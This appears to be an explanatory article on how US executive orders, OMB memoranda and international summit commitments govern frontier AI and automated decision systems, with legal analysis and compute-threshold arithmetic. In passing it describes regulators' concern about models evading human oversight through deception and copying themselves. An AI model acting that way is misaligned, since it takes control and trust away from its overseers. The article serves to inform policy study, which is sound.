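# Executive orders and international summit commitments on frontier AI and automated decision systems

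## What these instruments are and what they govern

Since 2019, governments have steered artificial intelligence mostly without passing new laws. The main exception is the European Union, with its AI Act of 2024, though some US states have also passed their own laws. US presidents have relied on executive orders and White House instructions to federal agencies. At international summits, governments have signed joint declarations and collected written promises from the companies that build the most capable systems. Officials can produce all of these faster than a legislature can pass a statute, but their successors can drop them just as fast, and many of the texts bind nobody outside the government that issued them.

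These instruments govern two kinds of system. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. An automated decision system is software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit.

### Executive orders and OMB memoranda

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies, based on the Constitution or on powers Congress has delegated. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an encyclopedia entry on a November 2025 order, defines executive orders as directives to officials within the executive branch. The government numbers each order and publishes it in the Federal Register, its official daily journal.

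Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is a typical case. It requires the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. AI developers may choose whether to work with the clearinghouse and whether to offer the government an early look at their models. One clause bars reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licensing scheme. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court, so if the secretary missed the deadline, the president could complain, but a company or a citizen could not sue on the basis of the order.

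An OMB memorandum is a binding instruction to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees their spending and management. Presidents tend to set the aim in an order and leave OMB to write the detailed rules. The main current example, Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, covers what agencies must do before they use "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

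A memorandum can stay in effect after a president revokes the order it implements. OMB issued an earlier memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024 to carry out President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but agencies still had to follow the memorandum until OMB replaced it that April.

### Declarations, commitments and soft law

A summit declaration is a text that governments agree on at an international meeting. The best known in this field is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized that frontier models could cause serious harm. The declaration is not a treaty and no parliament ratified it. A government that ignores it faces few consequences beyond some embarrassment.

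A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty written into it. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made several such commitments to the Biden White House, including a promise to test their models before release.

Lawyers use "soft law" as the wider term for written commitments, including declarations and company promises, that create expectations but no duty a court will enforce. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. These frameworks are policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company that missed the deadline broke no law, but outsiders could check whether it had published a framework on time. Soft law can provide little more accountability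 than that.

These documents often bind some parties but not others. Executive Order 14409 gives orders to the Treasury secretary but only invites developers to participate. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, points out that this voluntary arrangement leaves gaps if major developers decline, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

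### Frontier models and the worry about capability

With frontier models, officials worry about what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. Biden's 2023 order was the most explicit federal attempt to put that worry in writing. Its text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), works across a wide range of contexts, and either performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

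The drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

People in the field call the last of these loss of control. A model counted even if its developer added safeguards, such as filters, meant to block the dangerous uses, presumably because users find ways around them.

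Trump's order of June 2026 has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which is based only on advanced cyber capabilities and excludes biological weapons and loss of control. The order contains no threshold. Officials set one through a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. The Congressional Research Service considers the category part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward AI security, such as protection from cyberattack. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check a model against it and dispute the result, as they could with the 2023 list.

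### Automated decision systems and the worry about error

The other worry does not depend on advanced technology. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. When records did not match, the program sent the claimant questions, often to an online account the person had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. State officials later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

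Error was one part of this. People also learned of the accusation late, or could not find out what it rested on, so they had no real chance to contest it. Bias is another concern. Biden wrote in the 2023 order that AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities" and deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare.

By contrast, the Congressional Research Service notes that in 2026 the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model that showed advanced cyber capabilities. The concern was that an unknown user might use the model to harm an unknown victim. A right of appeal is useless against this kind of danger, since a hospital whose network goes down has no decision to appeal. The rules have to apply to the developer, preferably before release, because nobody can reliably recall a model once copies are in circulation.

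The remedy for frontier models would have failed just as badly in Michigan. Government hackers could have tested MiDAS for a month and found nothing, because it was a modest program with no dangerous capability. It would also have fallen below every size threshold ever proposed. The claimants needed notice, an explanation, and a person with the power to reverse the finding. Those are duties for the agency that uses the software, and they must apply to every decision, long after launch.

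The categories overlap. An agency that used a frontier model to sort benefit claims would have both problems, and passing a test for one would provide very little evidence about the other.

### The main instruments, 2019 to December 2026

An executive order normally stands until a president revokes or replaces it, unless it includes an expiry date. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. Later documents suggest that other orders remain in effect. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI*, Trump's July 2025 order on the AI models that agencies buy, builds on an order he issued in December 2020. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his December order aimed at state AI laws, relies on his January 2025 order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and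 Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June, lists both the July and December 2025 orders among his achievements.

| Instrument | Addressee | Binding? | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859, American AI Initiative (February 2019) | US federal agencies | Yes, on agencies | Yes; no revocation known |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (April 2019) | Canadian federal departments | Yes, as internal government policy | Yes, as amended |
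| Executive Order 13960, trustworthy AI in government (December 2020) | US federal agencies | Yes, on agencies | Yes; a basis for the July 2025 order |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (November 2021) | UK public bodies | For central departments since 2024, by policy and not by statute | Yes; no withdrawal known |
| Company commitments to the White House (July 2023) | Seven AI companies at first | No | Never had legal force; meant to last until regulation covers the same ground |
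| Executive Order 14110, safe and trustworthy AI (October 2023) | US federal agencies, with some duties for developers | Yes | No; revoked January 20, 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | No | Never had legal force; no end date |
| OMB memorandum M-24-10 (March 2024) | US federal agencies | Yes, on agencies | No; replaced April 2025 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 AI companies at first | No | Never had legal force; no end date |
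| Executive Order 14179, removing barriers to AI leadership (January 2025) | US federal agencies | Yes, on agencies | Yes; a basis for the December 2025 order |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 signatories, without the US and UK | No | Never had legal force; no end date |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | US federal agencies | Yes, on agencies | Yes; no replacement known |
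| Executive Order 14319, "woke AI" in purchasing (July 2025) | US federal agencies | Yes, on agencies; on vendors only through contracts | Yes; on the White House list of June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14365, national AI policy framework (December 2025) | US federal agencies | Yes, on agencies | Yes; on the White House list of June 2026 |
| New Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | Governments that endorsed it | No | Never had legal force; no end date |
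| Executive Order 14409, AI innovation and security (June 2, 2026) | US federal agencies; AI developers by invitation | On agencies only | Yes; no revocation known |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (June 5, 2026) | US national security agencies | Yes, on agencies | Yes; no revocation known |
| Executive Order 14434, "super intelligence" (September 29, 2026) | US federal agencies | Yes, on agencies | Yes; agencies were applying it in December 2026 |
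| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 29, 2026) | Six technology companies | No | Never had legal force; no withdrawal known |

### Why federal documents now say "super intelligence"

Recent US documents use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with these terms in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, to the extent the law permits. Trump objected that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had put two replacements to a vote on social media, where "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On the day he signed the order, the heads of six companies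 signed an accord on the safety of their models, which *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) describes as having no legal enforcement mechanism.

The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but does not change the law. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey stresses that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. Only Congress can change the statute, and Representative Ted Lieu of California has predicted that it will keep the term "artificial intelligence".

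The word is an unfortunate choice, since researchers already use "superintelligence" for a mind that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. In a federal document it now means anything that meets the old definition of AI, including a small statistical model that scores benefit claims. Lawyers at Wiley Rein (2026) warn in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* of complications if federal vocabulary diverges from the terms in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programs.

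Official terms for AI have begun to diverge. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on September 30 that keeps state agencies using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's order, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), but "Super Intelligence" and "AI" still appear side by side. A State Department page on its AI supply-chain initiative uses "Super Intelligence" in the description and "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced 12 research projects to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of them have "AI" in their names.

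## Where an executive order gets its force and where it stops

Trump could make every federal agency write "super intelligence" because agencies work for the president. AI companies do not, so an order to change their behavior needs a firmer legal basis. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that the Constitution never mentions executive orders and that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Courts still give an order legal effect if Article II of the Constitution or a delegation from Congress supports it. In 2008 the Supreme Court gave no effect to a presidential memorandum meant to enforce an International Court of Justice ruling, because neither source supported the memorandum.

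### From a signature to a binding rule

An agency or the White House usually drafts an order. The Office of Management and Budget circulates it for comment, Justice Department lawyers check whether it is legal, and the president signs it. John F. Kennedy set out this procedure in a 1962 executive order, and presidents can skip it without legal penalty.

Orders that only manage the executive branch often cite their authority in a stock phrase. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) opens by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a statute. Orders aimed at companies tend to be more specific. Section 4.2 of Biden's 2023 order (archived on govinfo) relied on two named statutes.

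One part of section 4.2, on foreigners who rent American computing power to train large AI models, shows the steps. Biden relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 to use powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). He then gave the Commerce secretary 90 days to propose regulations that would make US cloud companies report such training runs. The companies would have had no duty to report until Commerce issued a final rule, because a proposed regulation is not binding.

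An order can take effect faster when Congress gives the power to the president personally. In 2025, Trump set tariff rates in the text of his orders. Biden's AI order was less direct. Even for the duty on developers to report large training runs, it instructed the Commerce secretary to require the reports.

### Why it matters what Congress has done

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The steel companies sued and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, argued that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and sorted cases into three groups:

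- With Congress's express or implied authorization, the president's power is at its maximum, and anyone who challenges the act has a heavy burden of persuasion.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight".
- Against Congress's express or implied will, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only if the matter lies beyond Congress's control.

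Truman's authority to seize the steel mills was at its weakest because Congress had already passed three laws on how the government could take over property, and he had used none of them.

Biden's clause on foreign cloud customers belongs with the acts that Congress authorized. IEEPA lets a president regulate foreigners' dealings in an emergency, and renting computing power to a foreign customer plausibly fits. The "super intelligence" order probably sits in the twilight zone, because no statute specifies which word the president must use in agency letters or forbids him to choose one, and the order does not change statutory terms.

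A clause in Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws comes closest to the lowest ebb of presidential power. It directs agencies to look for discretionary grants they could withhold from states whose AI laws the administration opposes. Congress had refused to block such laws itself. The Senate voted 99–1 against a similar provision, according to the National Law Review, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* describes a later failed attempt to add one to a defense bill.

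Congress's refusal to pass a bill is weaker evidence of its will than a statute, but the *Youngstown* majority counted Congress's 1947 rejection of a seizure proposal against Truman. An agency applying the clause acts with Congress's authorization only if a grant statute permits such a condition. Jackson called his own scheme "somewhat over-simplified", and the Supreme Court has since described a spectrum running from explicit authorization to explicit prohibition.

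### The levers and their limits

Directing agencies is the safest use of an executive order, and it can redirect a lot of government work. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, counted 136 requirements in Biden's 2023 order, according to The Washington Times (2024). He expected the order to redirect at least tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of hours of government work.

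But a president's instruction does not give an agency any power that Congress withheld. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) makes this point about the December 2025 order, which could not cancel state laws itself and could only tell federal officials to try lawful ways of doing so. Presidents also differ on how far they may command independent regulators, which Congress partly shielded from White House control. Biden's order left these regulators out of its definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to act. Trump's December order instructs two of them, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission.

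**Emergency economic powers** reach private companies, but mainly in their dealings with foreigners. As the Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), IEEPA, a 1977 law, requires the president to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, and to declare a national emergency. The president may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These powers mostly don't cover an American company that trains a model at home and sells it to Americans, however dangerous the model. That would explain why Biden's clause covered cloud companies only when a foreign person was involved.

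The **Defense Production Act**, which dates from the Korean War, can reach purely domestic companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the Act's Title VII, which lets the government gather information and which Biden used for his reporting duty, from the much more coercive Title I. Under Title I, the government can require a company to accept a contract and to fill government orders first. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

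In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act, probably meaning Title I, because the company would not let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the Act's broad wording arguably favored the government if it only wanted Claude without those contract terms. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, argues that if Congress meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have stated that clearly in the Act. A Commerce Department regulation also lets companies refuse orders for such things by default.

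The Act also requires a president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met, before using Title I to control its general distribution in the civilian market. Congress must keep renewing the Act, and the extension in force during the Anthropic dispute ran through September 2026. In practice, "national defense" has proved a flexible term. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes both parties for stretching it to subsidize favored industries. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*.

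A president can use **purchasing and grant conditions** to set terms for those who want federal money, as Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" does for companies that want to sell to the government. The terms must not conflict with a statute. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down President Bill Clinton's order barring contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, a practice federal labor law allowed.

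Grant conditions are more open to legal challenge because the spending power belongs to Congress. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down Trump's order to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Applying Jackson's scheme, the court found the president's power at its "lowest ebb" because Congress had not delegated any power to add that condition.

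A president who has no practical means of compelling compliance, or is unwilling to use one, can only ask for it. Trump's June 2026 order asks developers for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order contains the framework of a workable regime but fails to make it mandatory.

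### What recent Supreme Court rulings imply

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute. Six justices held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, and noted that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included one. So a president could not, for instance, use IEEPA to charge foreign customers a fee for training models on American chips.

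Reporting rules for cloud companies look safer after the ruling. The Court described IEEPA's listed powers as things a president might do when "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Requiring cloud companies to report their foreign customers is close to the second.

The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues relied on the doctrine, three others in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute like IEEPA. The part of Roberts's opinion that relies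 on the doctrine is therefore not binding, though the Court has used it in earlier cases, including one on canceling student loans.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* finds the decision's deeper significance in the Court's refusal to read extra discretion into a statute because it involves foreign affairs. That is a fair reading of the result, but only three justices expressly rejected a foreign affairs exception to the doctrine.

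If a president claimed that the Defense Production Act allowed a licensing system for frontier models, challengers would cite Roberts's observation that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in half a century. They would ask why nobody had found a licensing power in an even older law. The government could respond that the Court, in the same case, contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary", and that the Defense Production Act contains similar words about allocating services. Those words would help justify conditions on services the government needs for defense, but probably not a permanent license requirement for every developer.

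In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which affects the agencies that carry out executive orders. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they still respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted. If the Commerce Department reads "national defense" to cover consumer chatbots, a court no longer has to accept that reading just because it is reasonable.

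In older cases, judges gave agencies great leeway in interpreting executive orders, but Richards noted in 2021 that this deference was already in doubt. In the sanctuary cities case, the attorney general interpreted Trump's order narrowly in a memorandum. The Ninth Circuit gave that interpretation no deference, partly because it did not match the order's text and seemed to be a response to the lawsuit.

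### Who can sue, and over what

Most AI orders end with the same few clauses. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, an annotated copy of the statutory definition of AI, reprints several of these orders. Like the June 2026 order, they create no enforceable right. Agencies must also implement them "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations".

The phrase "consistent with applicable law" means that an agency must follow an order only as far as statutes allow. Government lawyers also cite the phrase in court to argue that an order cannot have required anything illegal. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in the sanctuary cities case because the order plainly called for withholding federal money from those cities.

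Despite the clause on enforceable rights, people can still sue if the government breaks a statute or the Constitution. The usual route is the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under that law, so challengers normally sue the officials or agencies that carry out an order. They must also show that the action harms them. Some typical cases:

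| Who complains | About what | Can they sue? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company | A Commerce rule that goes beyond IEEPA | Yes, to set aside the rule |
| A state | An agency withholds a grant on a condition Congress never authorized | Yes, against the agency or its officials |
| A person whose benefits an agency cut using software | The agency skipped a safeguard that appears only in an order | Not under the order; only if the agency also broke a statute or the Constitution |
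| An advocacy group | An agency missed a deadline in an order | No |

A successful court challenge to an executive order can take a long time. Trump announced the first IEEPA tariffs on February 1, 2025. Lower courts ruled against them that year but paused their rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision more than a year later. Trump then imposed new tariffs under a different statute.

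### What happened to Biden's order

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months before Executive Order 14148 revoked it as part of a long list. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its section 5 addressed what agencies had already done under Executive Order 14110.

The instructions themselves ended immediately. Agencies no longer had to meet the remaining deadlines, and Commerce no longer had an order to collect reports from developers or to propose rules for cloud companies.

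Section 5 directed three White House advisers, including those for science and national security, to review everything agencies had already done under the old order and identify anything that might conflict with Trump's policy of "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose doing so, where the law allowed. If that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump's order also gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their AI purchases. OMB replaced M-24-10 only after the deadline.

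Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order left in place anything that had its own legal basis. Biden's order took its definition of AI from a law enacted in 2021, and Trump's order uses the same definition. The national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, also survived because it did not depend on Biden's order. A final regulation would have been the hardest to undo, because an agency generally needs a new rulemaking to repeal one. But much of Biden's order called for guidelines, reports and proposed rules, which a new administration can drop much more easily.

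Trump did not revoke all of Biden's AI orders at once. The order on data centers, which Biden signed in his last week in office, stayed in force until Trump revoked it in July 2025.

### The argument over governing by order

Supporters of executive orders emphasize their speed. The Congressional Research Service, in a briefing on presidential transitions, notes that an administration can set its preferred policies sooner by order than through laws or regulations. Speed matters a lot for AI because a leading model can become obsolete while a bill is still in committee.

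Another argument is that executive orders draw on agency expertise. The legal scholar Tara Leigh Grove, whose research Richards draws on, interviewed former officials and found that orders commonly go through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments from the agencies that know the subject, so a typical order is more than one person's whim. However, this process is only a custom, and *The New York Times* reported that Trump's first travel ban, in 2017, had little or no legal review.

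The legal scholar Jack Beermann points out that an incoming president who dislikes an executive order can undo it by issuing another. Richards gives the example of a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post it in 1992, Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush brought it back in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. If the next president revokes an order, an AI developer that built a testing program around it loses more than a contractor that put up a notice, so the developer has a reason to do the minimum.

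Legitimacy is the harder problem. At a House hearing in March 2024 (transcript on govinfo), a representative from South Carolina called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act executive overreach and "quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. Two years later, a Republican administration threatened to use a far more coercive part of the same Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes the irony and argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. Biden's use of the Act had also made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all.

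These objections suggest that orders work best for managing the government's own use of AI, where the president is clearly in charge and reversing an order does relatively little harm. Orders are a poor basis for duties that developers must follow for years.

Powers that Congress delegates to the president can also be hard to take back. Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and thought them compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. In *Learning Resources*, Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that without a demand for clear authorization, powers that pass to the executive "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". A new president can cancel an AI order in a day, but if Congress passes a bill to withdraw the power behind it, the president can veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds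 vote in both houses.

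## The order that made developers report large training runs

Section 4.2 of Biden's 2023 order was the only US attempt to impose requirements on frontier developers by executive order. It required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, the security around the resulting models and the results of safety tests. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. The Commerce Department started collecting this information in January 2024, and the requirement ended a year later when Trump revoked the order.

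### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model with dangerous abilities. Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such models generally learn by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human-written labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text.

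These companies had to report:

- any current or planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

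A developer can't know before training a model how good it will be at dangerous tasks, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until Commerce chose its own. Commerce proposed changes in September 2024.

| What counts | Order, October 2023 | Commerce proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | Same number, but in a separate survey |
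| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, in one or more data centers |

### The arithmetic of training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

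training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more per parameter. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. That is a little over a third of the order's threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to cross it.

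A cluster at the reporting threshold could reach the training threshold in about a month. Clusters never reach their theoretical maximum speed, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ operations per second and running at 40% of that rate would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, and would pass the biology threshold in about 42 minutes. A cluster half the size would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶, so a developer could stay under the cluster threshold and still have to report the training run.

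The order did not say whether a chip's speed should include gains from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The answer changes how many chips it takes to reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis from November 2023, cites Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, then the leading AI chip. That figure assumes sparsity, and at that speed about 50,000 chips reach the threshold. Without sparsity, the chip is half as fast, so about 100,000 are needed. Commerce's proposal resolved the question by excluding sparsity.

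### From a survey to a quarterly rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS wanted a regulation for regular reports, and that September it published a draft in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

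Under the draft, anyone in the United States who planned a training run or a cluster above the thresholds within the next six months would have to email BIS by the next quarterly deadline. BIS would then send questions, with answers due in 30 days, and could ask for clarifications, with answers due in seven days. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all large technology companies, exceeded the thresholds, and that the rule would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total.

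Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, considered the reporting burden light because developers would mostly have to send an email or two every few months. But BIS could add questions beyond the topics in the order, and companies that did not comply risked civil and criminal penalties.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The order cited the Defense Production Act without saying which part applied. BIS relied on section 705, which lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when the president considers it necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

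In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2024) argued that this was a misuse of the Act. The Act is meant to get the country the goods it needs for defense, usually by putting government orders first or paying companies to expand production. Section 4.2 instead required confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract, and if anything it discouraged production by attaching duties to the largest models.

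Chilson also objected that the Act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, since the United States already led the world in AI. Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and Chilson argued that a president could not move before Congress did by citing the Act in general terms. In the govinfo transcript of the same hearing, the South Carolina representative who called the order illegal added that the new powers had "no logical sunset", because AI is not going away.

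Bullock conceded that the use was new. Earlier surveys under section 705, including one that BIS did on AI in 1994, had looked at one industry for a limited time and ended in a report. But the Act does not rule out continuous surveys, and Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

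The emergency argument is weak, because the wording of section 705 does not require an emergency. The objection about purpose is harder to dismiss, since the information has to help the government administer an act about defense production. BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI, so the government needs to know which advanced models exist, whether they are reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS also said it needed to ask about biological weapons to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use the models, which is less convincing. Still, the Act leaves a great deal to the president's judgment, and the government would probably have won a case about reports alone. A requirement that models pass a test before release would have been much harder to defend.

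No court ruled on the matter. A challenge would probably have had to come from a developer, and according to Bullock none of the leading developers objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. The most vocal opponents were groups that had nothing to report, such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, which asked BIS to withdraw the rule.

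At the end of October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in mid-November, after Trump won the election. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the rule, and no final version is known.

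The power to ask questions comes from the Act, not from Biden's order, and a 2012 order delegates that power to Commerce. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a later administration could send another survey without new legislation.

### Identity checks for foreign cloud customers

Section 4.2 also covered foreigners who rent American computing power, this time under emergency economic powers. The order listed what foreign resellers of US cloud services should record about their foreign customers, including names, addresses, sources of payment and the IP addresses they log in from. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do.

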